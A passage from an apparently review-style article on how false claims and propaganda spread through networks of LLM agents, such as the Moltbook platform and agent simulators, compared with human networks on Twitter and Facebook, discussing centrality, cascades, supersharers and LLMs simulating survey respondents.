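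The same commenter would also explain why the mean distance between agents is only 2.39 links, since it connects most of them in two steps. Short distances may be a weak predictor of how a claim spreads, because a commenter that leaves a formulaic message under thousands of posts does not necessarily carry information from one post to another.

Agents that attract attention are mostly not the ones that comment most. Price and colleagues made two rankings of agents, one by how much their posts drew comments from active commenters and the other by how much they commented on prominent authors. The two top-20 lists had no agent in common. Li and colleagues found a weak correlation of 0.21 between the number of agents commenting on an agent and the number it commented on. "Hub" can mean either a widely discussed author or a prolific commenter, so researchers who use hubs to predict spread have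 to specify which they mean.

Votes were even more concentrated than comments, with the top 1% of accounts receiving 97% of upvotes. The earliest quarter of accounts to post averaged 1,692 upvotes each, while the latest quarter averaged 1.9. The early accounts had more time to collect votes, so this comparison exaggerates any advantage of posting early.

### Has anyone measured false claims there?

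No published study seems to have followed a known false claim from agent to agent on Moltbook. Researchers have instead measured how common certain kinds of content are, or how often agents repeat one another's phrases.

Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, used GPT-4o-mini to look for political propaganda in 673,127 posts. They found it in 1% of posts, and 50 agents wrote 49% of the propaganda posts, a concentration that also occurs among people who share propaganda. Propaganda need not be false, so these figures don't measure misinformation.

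Among comments on these posts, 6.6% were also political propaganda, compared with 2.1% of comments on posts that were neither political nor propaganda. Propaganda may encourage more propaganda, or the same kinds of agents may gather around political subjects. Most of the comments, 69%, were neither political nor propaganda. Jose and colleagues found limited evidence of amplification, but they did not follow threads or study changes over time.

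In *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, Yee and Koh (2026) come closer to measuring spread. They identified 10,323 cascades among 90,704 agents, defining a cascade as a set of posts by at least two agents that share a phrase of two to five words. Most were small and a few were very large. The method does not test whether a phrase is true, and agents can use the same phrase without copying each other. For example, Price and colleagues found hundreds of near-identical commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

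Yee and Koh's two estimates of how exposure affects adoption also conflict. In one statistical model, the chance that an agent uses a phrase rises with each exposure up to about 22 exposures. In the other, each additional exposure is associated with a 47% lower rate of adoption. Yee and Koh interpret both results as diminishing returns, but under diminishing returns each early exposure would still raise adoption, though by less than the one before, whereas in the second model adoption falls from the start.

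Human involvement makes all of these results harder to interpret. Price and colleagues cite reports of a security flaw, which also suggested that the site did little to check whether an account belonged to an agent or a person. One person may run many agents, and people may pose as agents. Price and colleagues found 413 posts with the same title, which they consider consistent with a coordinated campaign. If one person wrote the instructions behind all of these posts, the repetition doesn't show whether the agents influenced one another.

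The most important missing data are records of what each agent read. An agent that comments on a post has probably seen it, but many others may read it without commenting, and the public data do not include who voted. The links in both analyses run from commenter to author, which is opposite to the direction in which a claim in the original post travels. Feeds that promote popular posts can also spread a claim between agents that have never interacted.

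A claim can travel along a path through the network only if each agent sees it before writing to the next. The median account's first and last recorded actions were 2.48 minutes apart, and 46% of accounts acted just once, so a network that combines several days of comments includes many paths that no claim could have followed.

Posts can also affect models outside the network. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that training models on Moltbook content lowered their scores on a test of truthfulness. Measures of the comment network could not predict this effect.

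### Does being central make an agent more influential?

If central agents spread more claims, the cause may be their persuasiveness rather than their position. Persuasive agents may attract more links and also convince a larger share of the agents that hear them. In their experiment, Zhang and Krishnamurthy prompt the receiving agent to consider how persuasive and confident a pitch is, so persuasiveness directly affects who becomes central.

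Suppose a hub has 20 readers and convinces 40% of them, while a peripheral agent has five readers and convinces 20%. The hub wins over eight agents and the peripheral agent wins over one, so the hub appears eight times as influential. If both were equally persuasive, the hub would be only four times as influential, because it has four times as many readers.

Fixing the network before introducing a claim solves only part of this problem. Agents whose claims spread can no longer gain links during the test, so their influence can't change their centrality. But agents that had already become hubs by being persuasive are still both central and persuasive, so the eightfold difference would remain.

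To isolate the effect of position, researchers could keep the links fixed and randomly reassign the agents, including their models and role instructions, to positions in the network. They could then introduce an identically worded claim at central and peripheral positions. Jain and colleagues avoid much of the problem because they drew the links without regard to the agents' answers or abilities. Their document test therefore gives better evidence that position matters. The test with larger models at the hubs instead shows how position and ability work together.

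No comparable experiment exists for Moltbook. Price and colleagues note that early accounts may have gained attention through better content, more experienced operators, promotion by the platform or a lack of competition. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), which studies how emotional tone spreads on Moltbook, similarly warns that reply links show association, not causal intent. Centrality could still help decide which accounts to monitor, because a predictor doesn't have to be a cause. But it would be a poor guide to what would happen if the platform promoted a different agent to the same position.

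Agents on an open platform can also stop listening to a source that has misled them, which a fixed network does not allow. To test whether agents abandon an unreliable hub before its error has spread, an experiment would need to let links change after the claim appears.

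## False news and persuasion in human networks

Researchers have tracked false claims among people on a larger scale than any agent experiment has. However, their data usually record who shared a claim but not the network it travelled through.

### True and false stories on Twitter

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, collected stories on Twitter that six fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. The data run from 2006 to 2017 and contain about 126,000 cascades, in which about 3 million people tweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times. A cascade is an original tweet and its unbroken chain of retweets. One story can have many cascades because different people can post it independently.

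They measured each cascade in four ways. Its size is the number of people in it, and its depth is the longest chain of retweets from the original tweet. Its maximum breadth is the largest number of people at any one depth. Its structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of people in the cascade.

False stories scored higher on all four. True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion*, which also studies rumours on Twitter, gives an average lifetime of 150 hours for false cascades and 72 hours for true ones.

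Well-connected accounts do not explain these differences. People who spread false stories had fewer followers than people who spread true ones, followed fewer accounts, tweeted less and had joined more recently. Degree alone would therefore have predicted that true stories spread further. Yet after Vosoughi and colleagues controlled for the original poster's followers, activity and account age, users were still 70% more likely to retweet a false story than a true one. Automated accounts do not explain the gap either, because they sped up true and false stories equally.

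One possible explanation is novelty. Vosoughi and colleagues found that false stories differed more than true ones from the tweets a sample of users had been exposed to in the previous 60 days. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust. These findings do not prove that novelty made people share the stories. Novelty could not have had the same effect on Baumann and Starnini's agents, which had no memory of earlier posts, but content also strongly affected spread among them.

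### The shape of a cascade and the shape of a network

Depth and breadth describe a cascade rather than the whole network. A cascade contains only the network links along which a claim actually travelled. Everyone in it except the first person has exactly one source, so it has no triangles and its clustering is zero, even if all its members follow one another.

A deep cascade is not evidence of long distances in the network, because the same network can produce very different cascades. In a complete graph of ten people, every distance is 1. If the other nine people share a claim directly from the first person, the cascade has a depth of 1 and a structural virality of 1.8. If each person instead shares it from the previous one, the depth is 9 and the structural virality is 3.67.

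The network still affects the cascade. *Social Contagion* (2012), a study of Twitter and the news site Digg, notes that a hub makes a cascade much broader but has less effect on its depth.

Another problem is that Twitter's data attribute every retweet to the original poster and omit the people who passed it on in between. Vosoughi and colleagues had to infer those steps from the timing of retweets and from who followed whom. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt 28,062 of the cascades under nine other sets of assumptions, with 100 random versions for each set.

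The results depended heavily on the assumptions. For cascades of more than about 100 people, on average less than a fifth of the links found in either a new version or the original reconstruction appeared in both. DeVerna and colleagues also compared the methods' overall results for depth, breadth and structural virality, and found significant differences in 122 of 135 comparisons.

The finding that false stories reached more people is more secure than the finding that they travelled deeper, because the depth of a cascade depends on how researchers reconstruct it and the size does not. Researchers who run their own agents can avoid this problem by logging every message.

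### Why cascade size changes the conclusion

Comparing the depth of true and false cascades could mislead even with perfect records, because larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) therefore compared true and false cascades of the same size, and most of the structural differences disappeared. False stories were more likely to reach 100 people, for example, but those that did had spread in much the same way as true stories that reached 100 people.

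A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose each sharer leads to a random number of new sharers, following a Poisson distribution with an average of R. The probability of a particular cascade of n people is then

probability = e^(−nR) × R^(n−1) / (c₁! × c₂! × … × cₙ!)

where cᵢ is the number of people who share directly from person i. The terms that contain R depend only on n and not on who shared from whom. Among cascades of the same size, R therefore has no effect on which shapes are common. But a higher R makes large cascades more likely, and large cascades are usually deeper.

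The table compares a story with an R of 0.5 with one that is 70% more infectious.

| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cascade size | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Cascades with a depth of at least 10 | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| Three-person cascades that form a chain | 67% | 67% |

The second story produces deep cascades about 90 times as often simply because it passes more easily from one person to the next. Someone comparing only depth might wrongly conclude that it spreads by a different mechanism.

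Juul and Ugander found that the cascades of videos, images, news and petitions still differed in structure when matched by size. The method can therefore detect differences in how things spread, which makes its result for true and false news more informative.

The result also affects what platforms should do. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander argues that restricting hubs or flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally. He recommends making false news less infectious, for example by encouraging people to consider a story's accuracy before sharing it. Among agents, this would mean changing the response function for false claims instead of removing links.

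### Slower but deeper on Facebook

For *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, and could see whose post each person had clicked to reshare, so they did not have to infer who shared from whom. Their data include about a billion posts that adults in the United States reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. They analysed the cascades of the 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, about 114,000 of which fact-checkers had rated "false".

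These false posts spread more slowly than other posts, the opposite of the Twitter result. Their cascades were also deeper and had higher structural virality, even among cascades of the same size.

González-Bailón and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to Facebook's rules. Celebrities, news outlets and brands usually post through Pages, which can have unlimited followers and had 17,956 on average. Users can have at most 5,000 friends and had 495 on average. Facebook made a Page's posts less visible after two false posts in 90 days, but it penalised users less. Users started 89% of the false cascades, so most false posts that spread began with a small audience and had to travel from friend to friend.

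The researchers could not test this explanation directly, but they suggest checking whether false cascades became shallower after Facebook extended the penalties to users, soon after the study period.

The number of people an account can reach helped predict how many saw a false post. Among false posts with at least 100 reshares, 10.6% of those from Pages received 100,000 views, compared with 2.7% of those from users. This is consistent with the agent experiments in which errors spread further from a hub, although Pages also differ from users in what they post.

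Facebook withheld the friendship network from the researchers for privacy reasons, so even these unusually complete records cannot show whether clustering or centrality predicts the spread of false posts.

### Hubs and the core of the network

Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, simulated diseases on four real networks rather than using records of actual spread. The networks included friendships among 3.4 million members of the blogging site LiveJournal and contacts between hospital patients in Sweden. How close a node was to the core of its network predicted the size of an outbreak that started there better than its degree or betweenness.

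To find the core, they first removed every node with one link and repeated this until no such nodes were left. The removed nodes have a core index of 1. They then removed nodes with two or fewer remaining links in the same way, giving those nodes an index of 2, and continued until no nodes remained.

A hub can have a very low index. Suppose it has one link to the rest of the network and 50 contacts who have no other links. Its index is 1, while each member of a group of six people who all know one another has an index of at least 5. The hub can infect its 50 contacts, but they have nobody else to infect.

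The advantage of the core index disappeared when Kitsak and colleagues randomly rewired the links while keeping every node's degree. The hubs all moved into the core, so the index gave almost the same information as degree. Degree worked better than the core index when the disease started at several nodes at once, because nodes in the core tend to be close together and outbreaks that start there infect many of the same people.

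The core index would add little in most of the agent experiments. In each of the five NetSafe networks, all six agents have the same index: 1 in the chain and tree, 2 in the cycle, 3 in the star with its ring, and 5 in the complete graph. In Baumann and Starnini's scale-free network, each new agent joined with three links, so essentially every agent has an index of 3, although one has 155 contacts. Passaro and colleagues set the degrees and then linked their agents at random, so the index should closely follow degree.

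In *Spreaders in the Network SIR Model* (2012), eigenvector centrality generally predicted simulated epidemics better than the core index did. Borge-Holthoefer and Moreno simulated rumours in *Absence of influential spreaders in rumor dynamics* (2011) and found that a spreader's position in the network made almost no difference to how far a rumour spread.

In their model, people may stop spreading a rumour when they contact someone who has already heard it. People in the core hear a rumour early but soon stop spreading it because they meet others who know it. Agents that repeat their answers in every round, as in NetSafe, would not stop in this way.

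Observations of Twitter show that cascades have privileged spreaders, which contradicts the rumour model. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* describes two changes that bring the model closer to the data. One makes well-connected people active more often, and the other lowers the chance that a person passes on a rumour to about 0.1%.

Pei, Muchnik and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for superspreaders of information in real-world social media*, used records of real spreading. In their largest dataset, which covers 9.6 million LiveJournal users, they counted information as passing from one blogger to another when the second linked to the first's post. The core index was better at identifying influential bloggers than follower count or PageRank, a relative of eigenvector centrality. It also did best on data from Facebook, Twitter and physics journals. Adding up the degrees of a person's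 contacts worked almost as well and required much less data.

These results are less conclusive than they seem. Only 32% of the spreading posts on LiveJournal followed a visible friendship link, so most of the spread took place outside the network from which Pei and colleagues calculated their measures. They also combined 21 months of posts, so if B cited A about one subject and C cited B about another, C still counted towards A's influence. Frequent posters have more chances to start such chains of citations, so an apparent effect of network position may partly reflect how often people post.

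### The few accounts that share most fake news

A very small number of people share most of the links to fake news sites. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) found that 0.1% of registered voters on Twitter accounted for nearly 80% of the sharing. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied a panel of 664,391 voters during the 2020 election and found that 2,107 "supersharers", or 0.3% of the panel, accounted for 80% of the sharing.

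They compared these people with the panel members who shared most of the other political news. The table gives averages for each group.

| | Supersharers | Heavy sharers of other political news | Whole panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links to political news per day | 15.9 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| Links to fake news sites per day | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Retweets as a share of all tweets | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.7% |

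Baribi-Bartov and colleagues measured network position by adding up the degrees of each person's contacts, as Pei and colleagues recommend. The median supersharer ranked in the 86th percentile of the panel on this measure. Supersharers' median score was only 29% higher than that of heavy sharers of other political news, but they posted about 28 times as many links to fake news sites. The two groups therefore differed much more in their behaviour than in their connections.

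Connections still affected how many people saw the links. About 5.2% of the voters followed at least one supersharer, and supersharers provided 24.4% of the fake news available to their average follower. An account's potential exposure is roughly its number of posts times its number of followers. An account with 300 followers that posts ten links a day can produce as much exposure as one with 3,000 followers that posts one, though ranking by degree alone would put the second account far above the first.

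Both studies classify websites rather than individual stories, so some of the links may lead to accurate articles. They also measure sharing and exposure, not whether anyone believed what they read.

Standard Twitter data can hide the influence of people who mainly retweet, because it credits later retweets to the original poster. DeVerna and colleagues estimated the missing steps in the chains of retweets and ranked the accounts again. The old and new lists of the most influential accounts had only about 10% to 33% of their combined members in common, depending on the platform and the length of the list.

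In most agent experiments, every agent responds in every round, so agents don't differ in activity. These experiments can isolate the effect of network position but would miss an agent that is influential because it posts constantly. Moltbook is closer to the human data, since 50 agents wrote almost half of its propaganda posts.

### Clustering and repeated encouragement

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the effect of clustering by assigning who was connected to whom. The 1,528 participants joined an online health community and received a fixed set of anonymous "health buddies". Some networks were clustered lattices and others were random, with the same number of buddies per person. When someone registered for a health forum, their buddies received an email inviting them to join.

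An average of 54% of people registered in the clustered networks, compared with 38% in the random ones. People were also more likely to register after hearing from several buddies than from one. Because Centola assigned the buddies, participants could not have chosen contacts who already shared their habits.

Banerjee and Moghaddas found a gap in the same direction among agents, for a claim close to its tipping point. But reinforcement may matter less for belief than for joining a forum. People have a reason to wait until several contacts have joined a forum, because each one makes it more useful, whereas repeating a false claim doesn't make it more accurate.

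Clustering may help less often than earlier work suggested. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (Eckles, Mossel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that combine local links with long ones between distant parts of the network. It shows that the long links speed up a complex contagion if people occasionally adopt after fewer exposures than their threshold. One such early adoption at the end of a long link can start a new group of adopters far from the first.

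This fits the narrow conditions under which Wan and colleagues found that clustering helps. Baumann and Starnini's agents sometimes shared a post after a single exposure, so long links could help claims spread among agents too.

### Persuasion between close friends

A link between two people does not show how much influence one has on the other. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) measured this influence on Facebook during the 2010 US congressional elections. Most users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had reported voting. One smaller group saw the reminder without the pictures, and another saw no reminder.

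The researchers estimated from public voting records that the message with pictures produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through the friends of people who saw it. Nearly all the indirect effect passed between close friends, whom the researchers identified by how often they interacted on Facebook.

Degree would be a poor predictor of this influence because it counts close friends and distant acquaintances equally. The experiment measured voting, not acceptance of false claims, but the same problem could arise wherever links differ in strength. In many agent experiments, every link works the same way, but in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, agents chose how much to hear from one another.

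### Critical mass and the number of contacts

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) found that a minority could change a group's convention once it reached a critical mass of about 25% of the group. Participants, in groups of 20 to 30 people, earned money when they and a partner chose the same name for a pictured face. Once a group had agreed on a name, the minority, who were working with the researchers, began to promote another.

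The exact figure is uncertain because, in a group this small, one person changes the minority's share by 3 to 5 percentage points. According to Passaro and colleagues, theoretical models give values from 10% to 40%, depending on their assumptions. The critical masses that researchers have measured in agents vary even more between language models, so the human figure is a poor guide to any particular one. The human experiment also let any two members of a group meet, so it does not show whether a smaller minority at a network's hubs would be enough.

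Network structure can affect whether a group reaches agreement at all. Passaro and colleagues cite an earlier human experiment in which groups agreed on a name when anyone could meet anyone, but not on a one-dimensional lattice or a random network with four links per person. Most of the simulated agents agreed on a four-link network, though usually more slowly. But these agents could play for up to 100,000 rounds, far more than people can, so the human groups may just have needed more time.

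Evidence on how the number of contacts people have affects their behavior seems to conflict. Baumann and Starnini cite research on Skype by Karsai and colleagues (2016), in which the fraction of a user's contacts that had to adopt before the user did appeared not to depend on the user's degree. They also cite research on Twitter, including Hodas and Lerman (2012), in which highly connected users were less likely to share any given message because they divided their attention among more messages.

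The two findings are partly compatible because they concern different quantities. If everyone adopts only after the same fraction of their contacts have adopted, a single contact matters less to someone who has many. The Twitter result therefore does not rule out a fraction rule, although attention is a different explanation for the decline.

Among Baumann and Starnini's agents, those with more contacts needed a smaller fraction of them to share before sharing themselves. The agents therefore did not follow a fixed-fraction rule, and a prediction based on the Skype result would underestimate how readily well-connected agents share.

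### Differences that affect prediction

People see only some of what their contacts post, whereas an agent's prompt usually includes every neighbour's message or an exact count of the neighbours' choices. The amount people can take in is therefore closer to fixed, and the closer it is to fixed, the less exposure extra links add. Density and spectral radius should predict spread better among agents that receive every message than among people, unless very long prompts cause agents to overlook some messages.

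González-Bailón and colleagues note that most social media users view posts but rarely share them, so a record of shares misses most of the audience. Agents in experiments usually have to respond to every claim they see, which makes exposure easier to measure but may produce reactions that would not otherwise occur.

People also tend to choose friends who resemble them. If two friends share the same false story, one may have influenced the other, or each may have been inclined to share it anyway. *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* (Liang, 2021) proposes a method of matching users by their followers to study these effects, and tests the hypothesis that influence weakens and similarity matters more as a message moves further from its source. If the hypothesis is correct, a single transmission probability would not describe a whole cascade.

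Receptive people may also follow the same sources. Among the tenth of voters who received the most fake news, 22.1% followed a supersharer, compared with 5.2% of all voters. Following a supersharer itself increases the fake news a person receives, which explains part of this difference.

A population of agents running the same model with the same instructions has no such pockets of receptive members. Suppose that in a human population and an agent population, everyone has four contacts and the average chance of accepting a claim is 30%. Among the people, that chance might be 60% in one community and zero in another. A new sharer in the first community has three contacts besides the source and persuades an average of 1.8 of them, so the claim can spread. If every agent has the same 30% chance, each new sharer persuades an average of only 0.9, and the claim usually dies out.

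Having identical agents becomes a disadvantage when they are more likely to accept the claim. If each agent had a 60% chance of accepting it, the claim could spread through the whole agent population, while the resistant community of people would still stop it. Mixing models could create some of the same barriers, but only if the models differ in which claims they accept and developers do not place the receptive ones throughout the network.

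Political identity also makes some human behaviour persistent. Supersharers were more likely than other voters to be older and Republican, and they dominated the sharing of fake news throughout the four months of the study. A person's past sharing can therefore help predict what they will share next. An agent's identity often comes from its instructions, which developers can change for thousands of agents at once. After such a change, the agents' past behaviour would be a poor predictor of what they share, even if the network's links stayed the same.

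## Language models standing in for people

Researchers often use language-model agents to predict how people would respond to misinformation. Predictions about network structure can apply to people only if the agents respond to their contacts as people do. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara tested part of this assumption by having models answer three surveys in place of the people who had taken them. The surveys covered public health (486 Americans in 2023), climate change (377 Americans in 2025) and pandemic politics (708 South Koreans in 2020).

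### From respondent to prompt

Participants judged false claims, such as the claim that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and said separately whether they would share each one. The health survey used seven-point scales for both questions. The climate survey offered two choices for each, and the Korean survey offered four levels of accuracy and three of willingness to share.

Participants also described the people they talk to. In the health and Korean surveys, their answers gave the number of contacts, the share of pairs of contacts who know each other, and details such as the contacts' ages. The health survey also covered the contacts' education and politics. The climate survey recorded how many people each participant discussed climate change with, how many of these were relatives, and how close they were. The number of contacts is a limited form of degree, and the share of pairs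 who know each other is the clustering around one person. Distance and most kinds of centrality would need data on the wider network.

The researchers turned each participant's answers into a profile covering demographics, attitudes and behaviour, and personal network. They told each model to adopt the profile and answer from it alone, and they asked about belief and sharing in separate queries. They used five reasoning models and four chat models, and ran the chat models both with and without written reasoning, which gave 13 sets of simulated answers.

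### Answers that follow the profile too closely

Choi and colleagues then used regression to predict the answers from the profiles. The table shows the share of variance the profiles explained in data not used to fit the regression. In the summary version, the profile gave overall scores instead of individual survey answers.

| Outcome | People | Models, full profile | Models, summary profile |
|---|---|---|---|
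| Health: belief | 6.9% | 83.1% | 68.7% |
| Health: sharing | 19.1% | 86.2% | 80.8% |
| Climate: belief | 10.2% | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Climate: sharing | 20.5% | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Politics: belief | 22.8% | 74.0% | 73.6% |
| Politics: sharing | 4.2% | 58.0% | 70.3% |

Belief and sharing were also more closely correlated among the models than among people. The rank correlation was 0.61 for people and 0.93 for models in the health survey, 0.42 and 0.96 for climate change, and 0.34 and 0.75 for politics.

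Both comparisons probably exaggerate the difference, because the researchers averaged the 13 sets of simulated answers before analysing them. Averaging removes random variation, while each human answer comes from one person. If the profile affected all 13 sets in the same way and their remaining variation were independent, a profile that explained only 27% of the variance in each set would explain 83% in the average. Models tend to make similar mistakes, so the true figure for a single model is probably higher than 27%, but the paper does not report it.

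It does report how well each model's answers matched those of the people it simulated. The table gives the rank correlations for the reasoning models given the full profile. The last row is the approximate correlation implied by the regression on people's own answers.

| Model | Health: belief | Health: sharing | Climate: belief | Climate: sharing | Politics: belief | Politics: sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
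| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| Regression | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

The regression did better than all five models on every outcome. It had the advantage of learning from other participants in the same survey, but the gap on sharing shows that the profiles contained information the models did not use well.

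### Attitudes and networks

The researchers tested which parts of the profile mattered by removing one part at a time and measuring the fraction of explained variance lost. For people, removing either attitudes or network features caused a substantial loss in all three surveys. For models, removing attitudes caused a large loss, but removing network features caused little or none.

This measure may understate the importance of network features for the models, because it divides the loss in explained variance by the total variance explained, which is much larger for the models than for people. The same loss of two percentage points is 29% of the variance explained in people's health beliefs but only 2.4% of the variance explained in the models' answers.

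A second analysis directly compared the size of each feature's effect in people and in models. The effects of trust in science, political leaning and social media use differed most, while those of network features generally differed less. The evidence that models overstate the effects of attitudes is therefore stronger than the evidence that they ignore networks.

### Training text and the wording of profiles

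One possible reason is that models learn from text that discusses misinformation mostly in terms of attitudes. In about 42,600 written explanations of the models' answers, political leaning and trust in science came up most often, and network features came up rarely. The researchers also searched the Olmo models' public training data for passages linking each feature to misinformation. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy appeared frequently in the 187 passages they found.

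These patterns fit the explanation but do not test it. The search covered only one family of models and could find only passages that named both the feature and misinformation. A model's written reasoning may also leave out what determined its answer. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on different text and compare their answers.

Choi and colleagues also suggest that network features are harder to use because a model has to combine facts about several people. The full profile lists contacts one by one, so the model has to work out their average politics. But attitudes still dominated both when the summary profile stated the average directly and when the network part moved from the beginning of the profile to the end, so neither the arithmetic nor the order seems to be the main reason they dominate.

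The instruction to answer only from the profile may explain some of the excess regularity in the models' answers, because people's answers also depend on experiences that no survey recorded.

### Describing a network and being in one

The profiles included roughly how many contacts a person had (k in the response function) but not how many of those contacts had adopted the claim (m), so the study did not test social influence. Baumann and Starnini gave their agents both numbers, and the agents' decisions depended strongly on each.

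Network structure can also affect agents whose prompts don't describe it. For example, an agent at the end of a chain receives a claim later than one in the middle. The models in the survey study exchanged no messages, so their weak use of network features provides little evidence about whether structure matters when agents communicate.

The same distinction may explain part of the difference from people. A person whose friends all know one another may have heard the same rumour from several of them before taking the survey. The network feature then predicts belief because of those conversations. A model that is given "network density: 0.48" has had no such conversations and would have to infer their effect.

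### People and models in the same positions

A fairer test would put people and models in the same network and let them respond to their neighbours. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) did this for cooperation instead of misinformation. It repeated an earlier human experiment in which players chose each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours or defect. Defecting against a cooperator earned 10 points, while mutual cooperation earned seven.

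One network was a lattice of 625 players with four neighbours each. The other had 604 players with two to 16 neighbours each. In a control condition, players kept the same number of neighbours but got new ones every round. The table shows the average rate of cooperation.

| Network | People, same neighbours | People, new neighbours | Models, same neighbours | Models, new neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
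| Lattice | 36.8% | 29.2% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Unequal degrees | 40.5% | 32.2% | 31.4% | 36.1% |

When neighbours stayed the same, people cooperated at similar rates on the two networks, and so did models. Keeping the same neighbours raised cooperation among people by about eight points on both networks. Among models, it raised cooperation by five points on the lattice but lowered it by five on the network with unequal degrees. The simulated figures appear to come from single runs, so more runs are needed to check this reversal.

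The model players also varied less from one another than people did. On the lattice, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 points among people and seven among model players. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues chose Llama 4 from nine models because its average cooperation rate on the lattice was closest to the human one, so a good match in the average was partly a result of that choice. The model players still adjusted to their neighbours' previous moves differently from people.

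### Simulated cascades against real ones

In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a simulator for up to a million agents and compared its cascades with 198 real Twitter cascades, each involving 100 to 700 users. They gave agents running Llama 3 8B the users' profiles, recent posts and follow links. The simulated cascades matched the real ones fairly well in size and maximum breadth but were too shallow. The typical error was about 30%.

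The follow links alone could not produce this match. When Yang and colleagues switched off the recommendation system, which also shows agents posts from accounts they do not follow, information spread much less. They attribute the missing depth to simplified recommendations and user profiles.

When a Reddit comment started with one dislike, agents in OASIS also tended to dislike it, whereas people tended to raise its score. A simulation whose agents follow early votes that people would resist could overestimate how much reinforcement from contacts helps a claim spread.

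Researchers still use OASIS, though not always to study networks. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) builds on it to study how agents react to different feeds and, by design, gives little attention to network dynamics.

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared more structural measures in *Ahead of the Spread*. To help detect fake news, they simulated how news stories spread among agents with personas based on real comments. The real cascades came from stories checked by PolitiFact, which covers politics, and GossipCop, which covered celebrities.

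| Measure | PolitiFact: real | PolitiFact: simulated | GossipCop: real | GossipCop: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 4.20 | 4.45 | 3.09 | 3.22 |
| Structural virality | 2.81 | 2.93 | 2.30 | 2.19 |
| Clustering | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.070 | 0.065 |
| Mean degree | 1.88 | 2.16 | 2.12 | 2.64 |
| Density | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.051 | 0.043 |

In the simulation, depth and structural virality were within 6% of the real values, and clustering was within 9%. Mean degree was 15% to 24% too high, and density was 38% too high in one set and 16% too low in the other. These are averages over many stories, so they do not show whether the simulation could predict a particular story's cascade. Gu and colleagues also count the number of fact-checking users as a match, but they fixed that number in advance.

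A simulation can come close to the real structural virality of a cascade and still be less accurate than a trivial guess. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, Huang (2026) simulated the spread of three hateful posts on Bluesky. The real cascades had structural viralities of 2.51, 2.16 and 2.29. The average error was 0.73 for agents with individual profiles and information about their neighbours, 0.99 without the neighbour information, and about 1.06 for simple rules. But assuming that everyone reposted directly from the original author would give a value of almost exactly 2 each time, and an average error of 0.32.

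Huang also found that follow links could explain only a small part of the spread of hateful posts. Even if every follow link between the accounts that reposted a hateful post had carried it, the post would have reached 8% to 24% of them, compared with 87% for a harmless entertainment post. Measures of the follower network would therefore be poor predictors of how far these hateful posts spread, however realistic the agents were.

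*MIDSim* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) simulated discussion of one event on Weibo, RedNote and Twitter, using both follow links and recommendations. Its error in total activity was only 2% to 7%, but it did not compare the shapes of the cascades. The chance of showing an agent a followed account's post was set at 1 on Weibo and RedNote and 0.055 on Twitter, while the simpler models ran mostly on default settings, so some of *MIDSim*'s advantage over them may come from tuning. The agents' comments left out some of the opposing views that real users expressed.

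### Opposite results for false news

Simulations differ even on whether false news spreads more than true news. *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested agents running GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on a scale-free network. Without fact-checking, the agents shared 1,206 true posts 153 times and 134 false posts four times, or about 13 shares per 100 true posts and three per 100 false ones. Vosoughi and colleagues found the opposite pattern on Twitter.

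*MOSAIC* suggests that safety training makes these models reluctant to pass on doubtful claims. The content may also have mattered, since the true posts were mostly popular, non-political news and the false ones came from a database of misinformation.

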